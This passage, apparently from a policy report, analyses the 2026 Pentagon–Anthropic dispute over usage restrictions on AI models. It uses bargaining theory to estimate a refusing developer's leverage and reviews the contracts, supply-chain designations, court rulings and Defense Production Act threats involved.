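Staff and customers, by contrast, push developers towards refusing. Strover (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* that after OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract, customers boycotted ChatGPT and the company's lead robotics researcher quit over the deal. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI revised its terms but still supplied the Pentagon.

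### How Google's willingness changed

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the clearest case of employees changing a developer's decision. Dozens of employees resigned in May 2018, a month after a staff petition (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

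Data Center Dynamics reports that the contract Google gave up was worth $9 million, and that Microsoft in 2019 and Amazon in 2020 took on about $50 million of related work between them. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that both were subcontractors to ECS Federal, which had been Google's partner on Maven. The Pentagon therefore did not have to find a new main contractor. The two subcontracts do not mention Maven, though others under the same deals do.

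Palantir later took the lead, winning a one-year deal worth up to $229 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Extends Controversial Defense Contract That Google Abandoned* (2022). Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, doubts that Palantir simply took over from Google. He explains in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that public records do not show what work Microsoft and Amazon continued to do. Either way, several companies were able and willing to do the work.

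In February 2025, less than seven years after making its pledge, Google dropped the promises about weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. Google cited global competition for AI leadership and said companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security.

Employees objected again in 2026, to a classified deal with the Pentagon, but this time Google went ahead. More than 560 signed an open letter against the deal the day before news of it broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and the total later reached about a thousand. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind,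 the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

Google still declined some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a Pentagon prize challenge for building voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware reports. xAI bid in the contest, while OpenAI offered only to translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not help control drones or select targets, according to Axios. Two months later Google agreed to allow "any lawful government purpose" for a general-purpose model. A company's recent decisions about the use in question are therefore better evidence for estimating p than its general principles.

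### What the willing developers agreed to

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Dario Amodei said the latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses the company objected to, according to Fortune (2026). *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a more detailed account based partly on private sources. By that account, the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight "as appropriate", a phrase Anthropic's lawyers thought would let the Pentagon escape the promise. In the last days of the negotiations, the Pentagon offered to drop most such phrases, and Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But the Pentagon insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans, and Anthropic would not agree.

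The government can legally buy personal data from brokers, so under a ban on unlawful surveillance it could still use a model to combine purchased location records, browsing histories and other data into a profile of each person.

OpenAI began negotiating on a Wednesday and signed that Friday. Its original contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. The revision it announced on March 2 explicitly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also requires a separate agreement before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can use OpenAI's services. If thezvi's account is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a promise about purchased data within days of refusing Anthropic a similar one.

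| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms sought) | Mass surveillance forbidden, including bulk analysis of third-party data | Fully autonomous weapons forbidden | Still under negotiation |
| OpenAI (as revised) | Deliberate surveillance forbidden, including with purchased data | Forbidden where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
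| Google | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust it at the government's request |
| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | No known limit beyond the law | Not public |

The comparison is incomplete because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Google's terms became public through a leak. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

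### Whether any of the limits can be enforced

OpenAI's surveillance clause is the strongest limit any of the three is known to have obtained, but it may have large gaps. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, described how a hostile government lawyer could get around it. In FISA, which the clause cites, "surveillance" is a technical term for intercepting communications, so analysing purchased data might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could mean only following someone over time, so the government could still run a single search for everyone who visited a particular mosque and then booked a trip to New York. Carson still thought the clause was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith.

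The weapons terms in OpenAI's contract largely restate existing rules, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* makes a similar point about Altman's public commitment to human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, and that its cloud-only contract rules this out. Anthropic reportedly thought the restriction made no difference, because such weapons would use the cloud anyway. A DeepMind researcher said that today's models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, so the restriction may prohibit something the Pentagon cannot yet do.

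OpenAI's most practical protection is its control of the safety software, because it can act on its own reading of the contract without first going to court. It is untested whether the Pentagon would tolerate a refusal it considered unlawful. Google has no such protection, since it has to change its filters when the government asks. Its language on surveillance and weapons states an intention, and experts told Nolan that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. xAI has no known limit to enforce.

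Even a perfectly enforceable clause in OpenAI's contract would restrict only OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's software blocked a search of purchased data, an analyst could try the same search with Gemini or Grok. The Pentagon's options for using frontier models therefore depend on its most permissive contract, as long as that supplier's model is good enough for the task.

### Whether developers can act together

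Just Security argued before the deadline that the small number of frontier models gave their developers leverage, but only if they used it collectively. If the others joined Anthropic in refusing, the Pentagon would have no frontier model for the disputed uses, but if they took Anthropic's business, every powerful customer would learn that pressure works. The article also argued that holding out was in the companies' own interest, because giving way would destroy the credibility of everything else they said about safety.

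Joint refusal was difficult because the companies were competing for the same classified work. One official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other three. Joint action is also legally risky, since competitors that agree on terms of sale may break antitrust law. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic, so the two never discussed what the Pentagon had offered them.

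OpenAI instead tried to establish a common standard by asking the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. If all the suppliers had signed the same limits, none could have won business by accepting fewer limits. But Google's terms two months later were weaker, so OpenAI's contract did not become the minimum standard.

Companies can create a norm without a formal agreement by separately making the same public commitment, as OpenAI and Google did when they said they shared Anthropic's objections. But a norm affects the estimate only if it makes companies turn down contracts, and OpenAI and Google both signed anyway. The norm would also have to include xAI. If OpenAI and Google were each 80 per cent likely to refuse a disputed use today and xAI only 5 per cent, the chance that all three refused would be about 3 per cent if they decided independently, and coordination between OpenAI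 and Google alone could not raise it above 5 per cent.

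## Estimating what an irreplaceable developer can obtain

If every other qualified developer also refuses, or none of them can deliver in time, the government has to bargain with the developer that refused first. That developer still cannot dictate terms, because the government can go without the model if the conditions are bad enough. Bargaining theory gives a rough idea of how much the developer can obtain.

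### How two sides divide a gain

Suppose a model is worth 100 to a government and the developer can supply it at almost no extra cost. An agreement creates a gain of about 100 for them to share, which economists call the surplus. Any price between these two amounts leaves both better off than no deal, so the size of the surplus doesn't determine the price.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the two sides would choose the agreement that maximises

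(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. If failure leaves both with nothing, a price of 50 gives 50 × 50, or 2,500, while a price of 70 gives 30 × 70, or 2,100. The product is largest at a price of 50, an even split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) point out in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill, so the result is a starting point rather than a forecast.

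Nash's formula leaves out the haggling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models it as two sides taking turns making offers. In one version both sides dislike delay, and in the other the talks may collapse before they agree. As the dislike of delay or the risk of collapse becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

When delay pushes the two sides to agree, the more patient side gets more of the surplus. If the government discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and the developer at 5 per cent, the developer gets 10 / (10 + 5), or two-thirds, of the surplus.

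### When an alternative improves the deal

An outside option is what a party gets if negotiations fail, for example by buying from someone else. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, argues that putting its value into Nash's formula as d is a common mistake. Doing so would mean that any alternative, however poor, improves the deal.

Suppose the developer is offering the government 50, and the government could leave the talks and get 30 from a weaker model. The government would lose 20 by leaving, so the developer can ignore a threat to leave. If the alternative is worth 75 instead, the government would leave rather than accept 50, so the developer has to offer it 75.

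| What the alternative is worth to the government | What the government gets if any alternative helps | What it gets if only a credible threat helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 75 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

Wickelgren cites experiments with students at the London School of Economics in which the rule in the last column predicted the results much better. Under that rule, a government whose best alternative improves from 0 to 30 gets no better terms. A second-rate rival developer may therefore not help the government negotiate, even though the government could use its model in an emergency.

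However, the rule depends on when a side can leave the bargaining. In the standard model, a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant in which a side can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That variant has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a threat to leave works even though it would not be credible in the standard model. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026, which had a fixed deadline, looks more like this variant.

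What each side gets while the talks continue also matters. Wickelgren gives the example of someone selling a house. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, because taking it ends the talks with the first buyer. Living in the house is an inside option, because the seller can do so while negotiating. Inside options do belong in Nash's formula as d.

The Pentagon had a valuable inside option, since it could use Claude for everything except the two forbidden uses during the dispute. Both it and Anthropic therefore lost little by waiting. A developer that suspended service during the talks would remove that option, but it would also stop earning money from the contract.

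### A condition for accepting a restriction

The following condition is this report's own simplification, and nobody has tested it. It uses three quantities, all measured in the same units over the same period:

- r is what the government loses by accepting the restriction.
- m is the refuser's capability margin, here expressed as the value the government would lose by using the best willing supplier's model.
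- s is the switching cost.

If unrestricted use of the refuser's model is worth 100, accepting the restriction leaves the government with 100 − r. Switching to the willing supplier, at the same price, leaves it with 100 − m − s. The government therefore accepts the restriction only if

m + s > r

| Situation | m | s | r | Value if it accepts | Value if it switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
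| Rivals not yet integrated | 5 | 20 | 15 | 85 | 75 | Accepts |
| Rivals partly integrated | 5 | 5 | 15 | 85 | 90 | Switches |
| Switching is free, small lead | 5 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 95 | Switches |
| Switching is free, large lead | 20 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 80 | Accepts |

The restriction fails when the switching cost falls from 20 to 5, even though neither model has changed and the government dislikes the restriction no more than before. Once switching is free, the restriction survives only if the refuser's lead is worth more than 15, three times its value in the first three rows. If the refuser's model succeeds on 80 of every 100 tasks and the value of the work is proportional to the number of successes, the rival's model would have to succeed on fewer than 68 for the lead to be that large.

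A lead that large would also have to last. If the government can switch developers freely, it can accept the restriction while the refuser is ahead and drop it as soon as a willing rival catches up. Measured leads at the frontier have tended to last weeks or months, so a restriction that depends only on a capability lead would probably last no longer.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the government plans, because the switching cost s occurs once, while r and m recur every year. If r is 15 a year, m is 5 a year and s is 20, switching costs 25 in the first year and accepting costs 15. Over two years both cost 30. Over three years, switching costs 35 and accepting costs 45. A government that expects to need the model for a decade should therefore switch at once, even though switching costs more in the first year.

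If the developer forbids only some uses, the government can also buy a model for just those uses from a rival willing to allow them. Suppose the forbidden use is worth 15 to the government, and the rival's model would produce 12 of that value and cost 2 to install. The government then loses 5 from the restriction rather than 15. It would readily accept the restriction, and the forbidden use would go ahead on the rival's model. A government's acceptance of a restriction is therefore poor evidence that the restriction prevents anything.

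### Applying the condition to the Pentagon

In February 2026, a senior official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government applications, which suggests m was small but above zero. Another said removing Claude would be enormously painful, so s was large. If Claude had stopped working that month, the department would have had a strong reason to accept Anthropic's terms.

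But Claude kept working. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic refuses Pentagon's new terms*, Amodei promised that if the department chose another provider, the models would stay available "for as long as required" on the terms Anthropic had proposed. The department therefore avoided most of the lost performance that makes switching expensive, and mainly had to pay for testing models and rebuilding workflows. In the example above, an offer like Amodei's could reduce s from 20 to 5.

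Anthropic gave up most of its bargaining power by making that promise. It had good reasons, since a sudden withdrawal could have endangered troops and would have confirmed the department's complaint that the company was unreliable. A developer that refuses on ethical grounds may often be unwilling to cause the harm that would make its refusal effective.

By September both terms had fallen. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude "each have different attributes depending on the mission". If so, m varies from task to task and is negative for some of them. Several models were now installed, so a developer that refused a use would need a large lead on that particular use for its refusal to constrain the government.

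### Why r can be large when the government plans no forbidden use

On February 26, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to TribLive. He said it also did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions would seem not to have blocked anything the department wanted to do, and r should have been close to zero.

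Parnell gave a different reason for rejecting them. He said, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, was more explicit in a post quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*. He wrote that his concern was that elected and appointed leaders should have exclusive control of technology embedded in the military, and that the dispute was not about Anthropic or its specific conditions. He said the department could not trust a system that a private company could "switch off at any moment".

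The district court later found that Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so Lewin's fear was partly mistaken. The fear still raises r, because the government acts on what it believes. A developer might therefore obtain more by proving that it cannot switch off its model on the government's systems than by offering a narrower ban.

Some of r comes from uses the government may want later. If officials see a 5 per cent chance of wanting a forbidden use that would be worth 40, that possibility adds 2 to r. For r to reach 15, the other 13 must come from the burden of arguing about doubtful cases, the risk that the developer will interpret the ban broadly, and the precedent a concession would set for other suppliers. The Pentagon was negotiating with three other suppliers at the time, so a concession to Anthropic could have weakened its position with each of them.

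The government's later conduct fits this explanation. A presidential memorandum of June 6 banned the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government gave up little, since the ban covers only surveillance that is already unauthorised or unlawful. The same memorandum let the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy. The administration was willing to set a written limit that it would interpret itself, but made it easier to drop suppliers that insisted on setting their own.

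Public statements may exaggerate r, because a buyer gains by seeming unwilling to compromise. The department's actions are better evidence. It removed Claude everywhere, at considerable trouble, which under the condition a government does only if r exceeds m + s. But some of s fell on contractors and military staff rather than on the officials who made the decision. Those officials also wanted to punish the company. One told Axios that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand". The removal therefore shows that those officials valued control highly, but not how much control was worth to the government as a whole.

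### What the developer stands to lose

A developer can credibly threaten to refuse only if it would rather lose the contract than drop its terms. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, and Axios put the company's annual revenue in February 2026 at $14 billion. Even if the department had spent the full amount in one year, that would have been 1.4 per cent of revenue.

The contract's maximum has since shrunk to 0.25 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an annualised figure based on about a month of sales. That revenue reached roughly $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that the company warned its growth could slow sharply, so sales already made are a safer measure. Anthropic took in $17 billion from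 July to September, or about $185 million a day, so the whole contract was worth about 26 hours of revenue.

Anthropic did not depend heavily on any other single buyer either. According to Sacra, no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, although the five largest together accounted for about a quarter. The company had also given up more money than this before, when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and lost what it says was several hundred million dollars in revenue.

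After the Pentagon announced its punishment, Anthropic declared that no amount of intimidation would change its position on the two uses. Bargaining theorists are sceptical of such declarations, because anyone can make them and most people can back down later. Binmore and colleagues write that an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. The Pentagon had reason to believe Anthropic, since losing the contract would hardly affect the company's finances.

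Anthropic could lose more than the contract, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that, according to the company, being designated a supply-chain risk could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* reports that Anthropic also said in its IPO prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections because of the dispute. A developer that considers only the contract's value will underestimate how much it could lose by refusing.

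### Hold-up after integration

A government faces almost no switching costs when it first chooses a model, because it has to install something anyway and the available models may be equally easy to install. Once staff have built workflows around the chosen model, changing supplier means rebuilding them. The supplier can then demand better terms than it could have obtained at the start, which economists call hold-up.

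With the numbers used above, the refuser could have demanded concessions worth up to 5, the value of its lead, before integration and up to 25 afterward. According to Wei and Shu, a military AI supplier can exert this leverage by suspending, narrowing or delaying access, or by raising its price.

A government that expects hold-up can fix the terms before it builds anything. It can also pay to keep a second model ready. If that costs 5 a year and reduces s from 20 to 5, the most the first supplier can demand falls from 25 to 10, so the government spends 5 to reduce its possible loss by 15. The Pentagon took both precautions in its January strategy, which set "any lawful use" terms and, according to Defense One (2026), mandated open-architecture systems.

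Hold-up can also work against the developer. Anthropic had supplied models on classified networks since June 2024. By the time the department demanded an end to the two bans in 2026, the company had adapted Claude for national security customers. It could not easily resell that work to a bank or a hospital. Anthropic was probably large enough to absorb the loss, but a small developer that had spent most of its money on security clearance might have had to give in.

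### One seller facing one buyer

A market with one seller and one buyer is a bilateral monopoly. An ordinary monopolist sets a price and customers decide whether to pay it, but in a bilateral monopoly neither side can set terms alone. The result can fall anywhere between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will give.

Classified US military work came close to this in February 2026, when the Pentagon was the main buyer and Claude was the only model installed. But the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more than Anthropic depended on it. Anthropic had thousands of other customers and could earn nearly as much without the Pentagon, which had no replacement for Claude ready. Anthropic lost this advantage over the following months, because the Pentagon found other suppliers and Anthropic could not find a comparable buyer for that work.

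If two equally good developers are willing to supply a government, it can play them off against each other until neither gets any restriction that the government dislikes. The reasoning is the same as in the reverse case analysed by Binmore and colleagues, where one seller has a single item and two buyers value it equally. In the stable outcome, the seller gets the full amount the item is worth to either buyer, because a buyer who offers less will lose the item to the other.

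In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that concentrated power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other side, which holds it in check. He called this countervailing power. Large retail chains, for example, could bargain with large manufacturers in a way that individual shoppers could not. By this reasoning, limiting a government that is the dominant buyer of military technology may require an equally strong seller.

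George Stigler, another economist, objected that two powerful parties might share the gains between them. The objection is particularly strong here because the people a government might put under surveillance do not take part in the negotiation. A powerful developer protects them only if it chooses to use its bargaining power on their behalf.

### Why a developer may take the money instead

A developer can use the same bargaining power to get a higher price. If p is how much more it charges than the willing supplier, the government accepts the whole package only if

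r + p < m + s

If m + s is 25, a developer that insists on a restriction costing the government 15 can charge a premium of just under 10. If it drops the restriction, the premium can rise to nearly 25. Insisting on the restriction therefore costs the developer up to 15 in income.

Suppose keeping the restriction is worth 4 to the developer and removing it is worth 15 to the government. Any extra payment between 4 and 15 for dropping it would leave both better off, so they have a reason to trade. If the restriction is worth 20 to the developer, the government won't pay enough to remove it. An irreplaceable developer will therefore limit the government's use only if it values the limit more than the government values being free of it, or if something prevents the trade.

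A developer is more likely to accept payment in place of a ban on certain uses if it doubts that it can enforce the ban. It can see whether a customer has paid, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an obeyed ban would be worth 20 to the developer, but it thinks there is only an even chance that the customer will obey, the ban is worth 10 and the developer should accept a payment of 12 instead.

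A developer that cares enough about a limit can also offer a discount. In the example where m + s had fallen to 10 and r was 15, a price cut of more than 5 would have persuaded the government to accept. This works only if a lower price can overcome the government's objection. An official who believes that no company should set terms for the military is unlikely to change his mind for a cheaper contract. Wei and Shu observe that the 2026 dispute was not simply about model quality or price.

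Anthropic's structure gives it more freedom than most companies to turn down money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Trustees with no financial stake can elect most of its board, and after the share sale a company that its founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. This makes it harder for outside shareholders to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions for money, though it does not oblige Anthropic to forbid any military use.

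Financial pressure could still change what Anthropic's leaders want. EconoTimes reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Some of those agreements require payment even if Anthropic uses less computing than planned, so a fall in sales could make every large customer harder to refuse.

At its present size, though, Anthropic would gain little by dropping its restrictions in return for more money from the Pentagon. The extra money from doubling the price of a $200 million contract would cover less than 0.3 per cent of the next year's computing bill. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would find the same deal much harder to turn down, because it would raise that revenue by a fifth.

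## What a government can do to a developer it cannot replace

A government that cannot replace a developer may still be able to force it to comply. The condition m + s > r leaves this out, because it describes a government choosing only between a restriction and another supplier. Suppose an attempt at coercion costs the government c, in legal trouble and lost cooperation, and works with probability q. The government then accepts a restriction only if

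r < m + s and r < c / q

If r is 15, c is 5 and q is one half, then c / q is 10. This is less than r, so the government will try coercion before it accepts the restriction, however good the refuser's model is. If courts would block four in five attempts at coercion, q falls to one fifth and c / q rises to 25. This is more than r, so a government with no good alternative supplier accepts the restriction.

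With the same numbers, the government has more reason to coerce a developer it cannot replace. If m + s is only 5, a successful attempt saves the government at most 5. An even chance of success is then worth at most 2.5, which is less than the attempt costs, so the government switches suppliers instead. If nobody else can supply the model, success saves the full 15, and an even chance of it is worth 7.5.

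A concentrated market also leaves the government fewer companies to control, which matters most when it wants to stop something. It needs only one compliant developer to obtain a service, but to keep a discovery secret or out of foreign hands, it has to control every company that has it.

### How states use the central points of networks

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) described a related pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist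 funding after September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

In these cases the government uses the company against a target abroad. The temporary export controls that Washington placed on Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026 fit this pattern well. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits it less well, because the company itself was the target.

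The theory also assumes that users cannot easily leave the hub. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, but a model is just as useful to a ministry if nobody else has it. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude in about seven months. Washington can also pressure any of the leading American developers, whether or not it has become central, because they are all under US jurisdiction.

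Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if its own laws and agencies allow it to. The same applies to AI companies, so what Washington can do to one depends largely on the legal basis of each instrument.

### Irrevocable licences

Contract terms are the mildest instrument, because they bind only a developer that signs. The government can legally set them because it is ordinarily free to choose what it buys and on what conditions. In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed an irrevocable licence that would have stopped a developer from withdrawing a model after selling it. The agency later narrowed the proposal.

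Duffy points out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can force the government to respect its contract only by threatening to end it. An irrevocable licence would remove that protection, because OpenAI could sue over a breach but could not take the model away.

An irrevocable licence does not help a government if the developer refuses to sign it. It also does not necessarily cover the next model, so a developer that is far ahead can bargain again with each release.

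### The two designations

A government can exclude a developer from procurement to punish it for refusing to sign. Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws on March 3, 2026. Four days earlier, he and President Trump had announced on social media much broader bans that covered every federal agency and any dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, even those unrelated to defence.

One of the laws, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). According to the legal publication Lawfare, an exclusion under FASCSA could cover all federal contracts. Duffy notes that both laws were responses to foreign threats, such as the Chinese company Huawei and the Russian company Kaspersky.

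| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Earlier public use | None | Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, in 2025 |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
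| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael. In court, the government stopped defending the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during operations, and conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on contractors.

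Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. She also stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The FASCSA case went straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

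Katsas held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates its product to deny the department a function when it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, even if its intentions are good. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its quotations match other accounts of the opinion.

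The majority had some evidence that refusals could interfere with the department's work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports in the record also said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the military operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

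Henderson argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit its meaning to deceptive and subversive acts. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". She therefore warned that the government could also designate whichever company replaced Anthropic.

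Her warning applies most clearly to OpenAI, which kept control of the software that blocks forbidden uses of its models. That control makes OpenAI's limits easier to enforce than Google's, but it also looks a lot like skilfully controlling a product to decline a request. The ruling therefore puts a developer at greater risk if it can enforce its limits than if it only puts them in writing.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts disagree about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, while Lin found that it acted largely because the company publicly criticised it.

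Both motives probably played a part. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin's explanation accounts better for the broad bans, since a refusal to sign one defence contract is no reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

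On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the court wrongly excused the lack of advance notice. It also argues that it received less due process than foreign groups accused of terrorism, and that Hegseth's own words show retaliation. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports the company on the statute, arguing that Congress's account of the threats it had in mind conflicts with the dictionary reading.

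On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant a rehearing. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the FASCSA exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

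### Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act

At a meeting with Anthropic on February 24, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act as an alternative to excluding the company.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can also go to prison for up to a year. The fine would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, though the prison term might matter to its executives.

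It is unclear whether the government can use the Act to remove a usage restriction. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its two bans are such terms, since they had always applied to the department. The government could reply that the rule covers only matters like price and delivery, or could rely on the president's broader power under the Act to allocate goods and services. No court has decided this question for an AI model.

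The government would find it harder to defend an order to retrain Claude than an order to hand over the existing model. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that Anthropic had a further defence based on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she disagreed with. Whether training a model counts as expression in the same way is an open question. A retraining order would also be harder to enforce than an order to deliver a file, because a court can hardly make a company's researchers do their best work.

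The department never carried out the threat. It had three other suppliers, so it could get what it wanted by switching instead of testing a doubtful legal theory. If it had had no other supplier, the Act would have been its most obvious remedy.

### Whether a company can be both dangerous and essential

A supplier can be both dangerous and essential, so the two threats can be consistent, although Lin treated them as inconsistent. A country that gets most of its gas from an unreliable neighbour has a security problem because it needs the gas. It may reasonably insist on deliveries this winter while building a pipeline to another supplier.

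Hegseth's order of February 27 followed this pattern. It excluded Anthropic permanently but required the company to keep supplying the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the best case for the government's position. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

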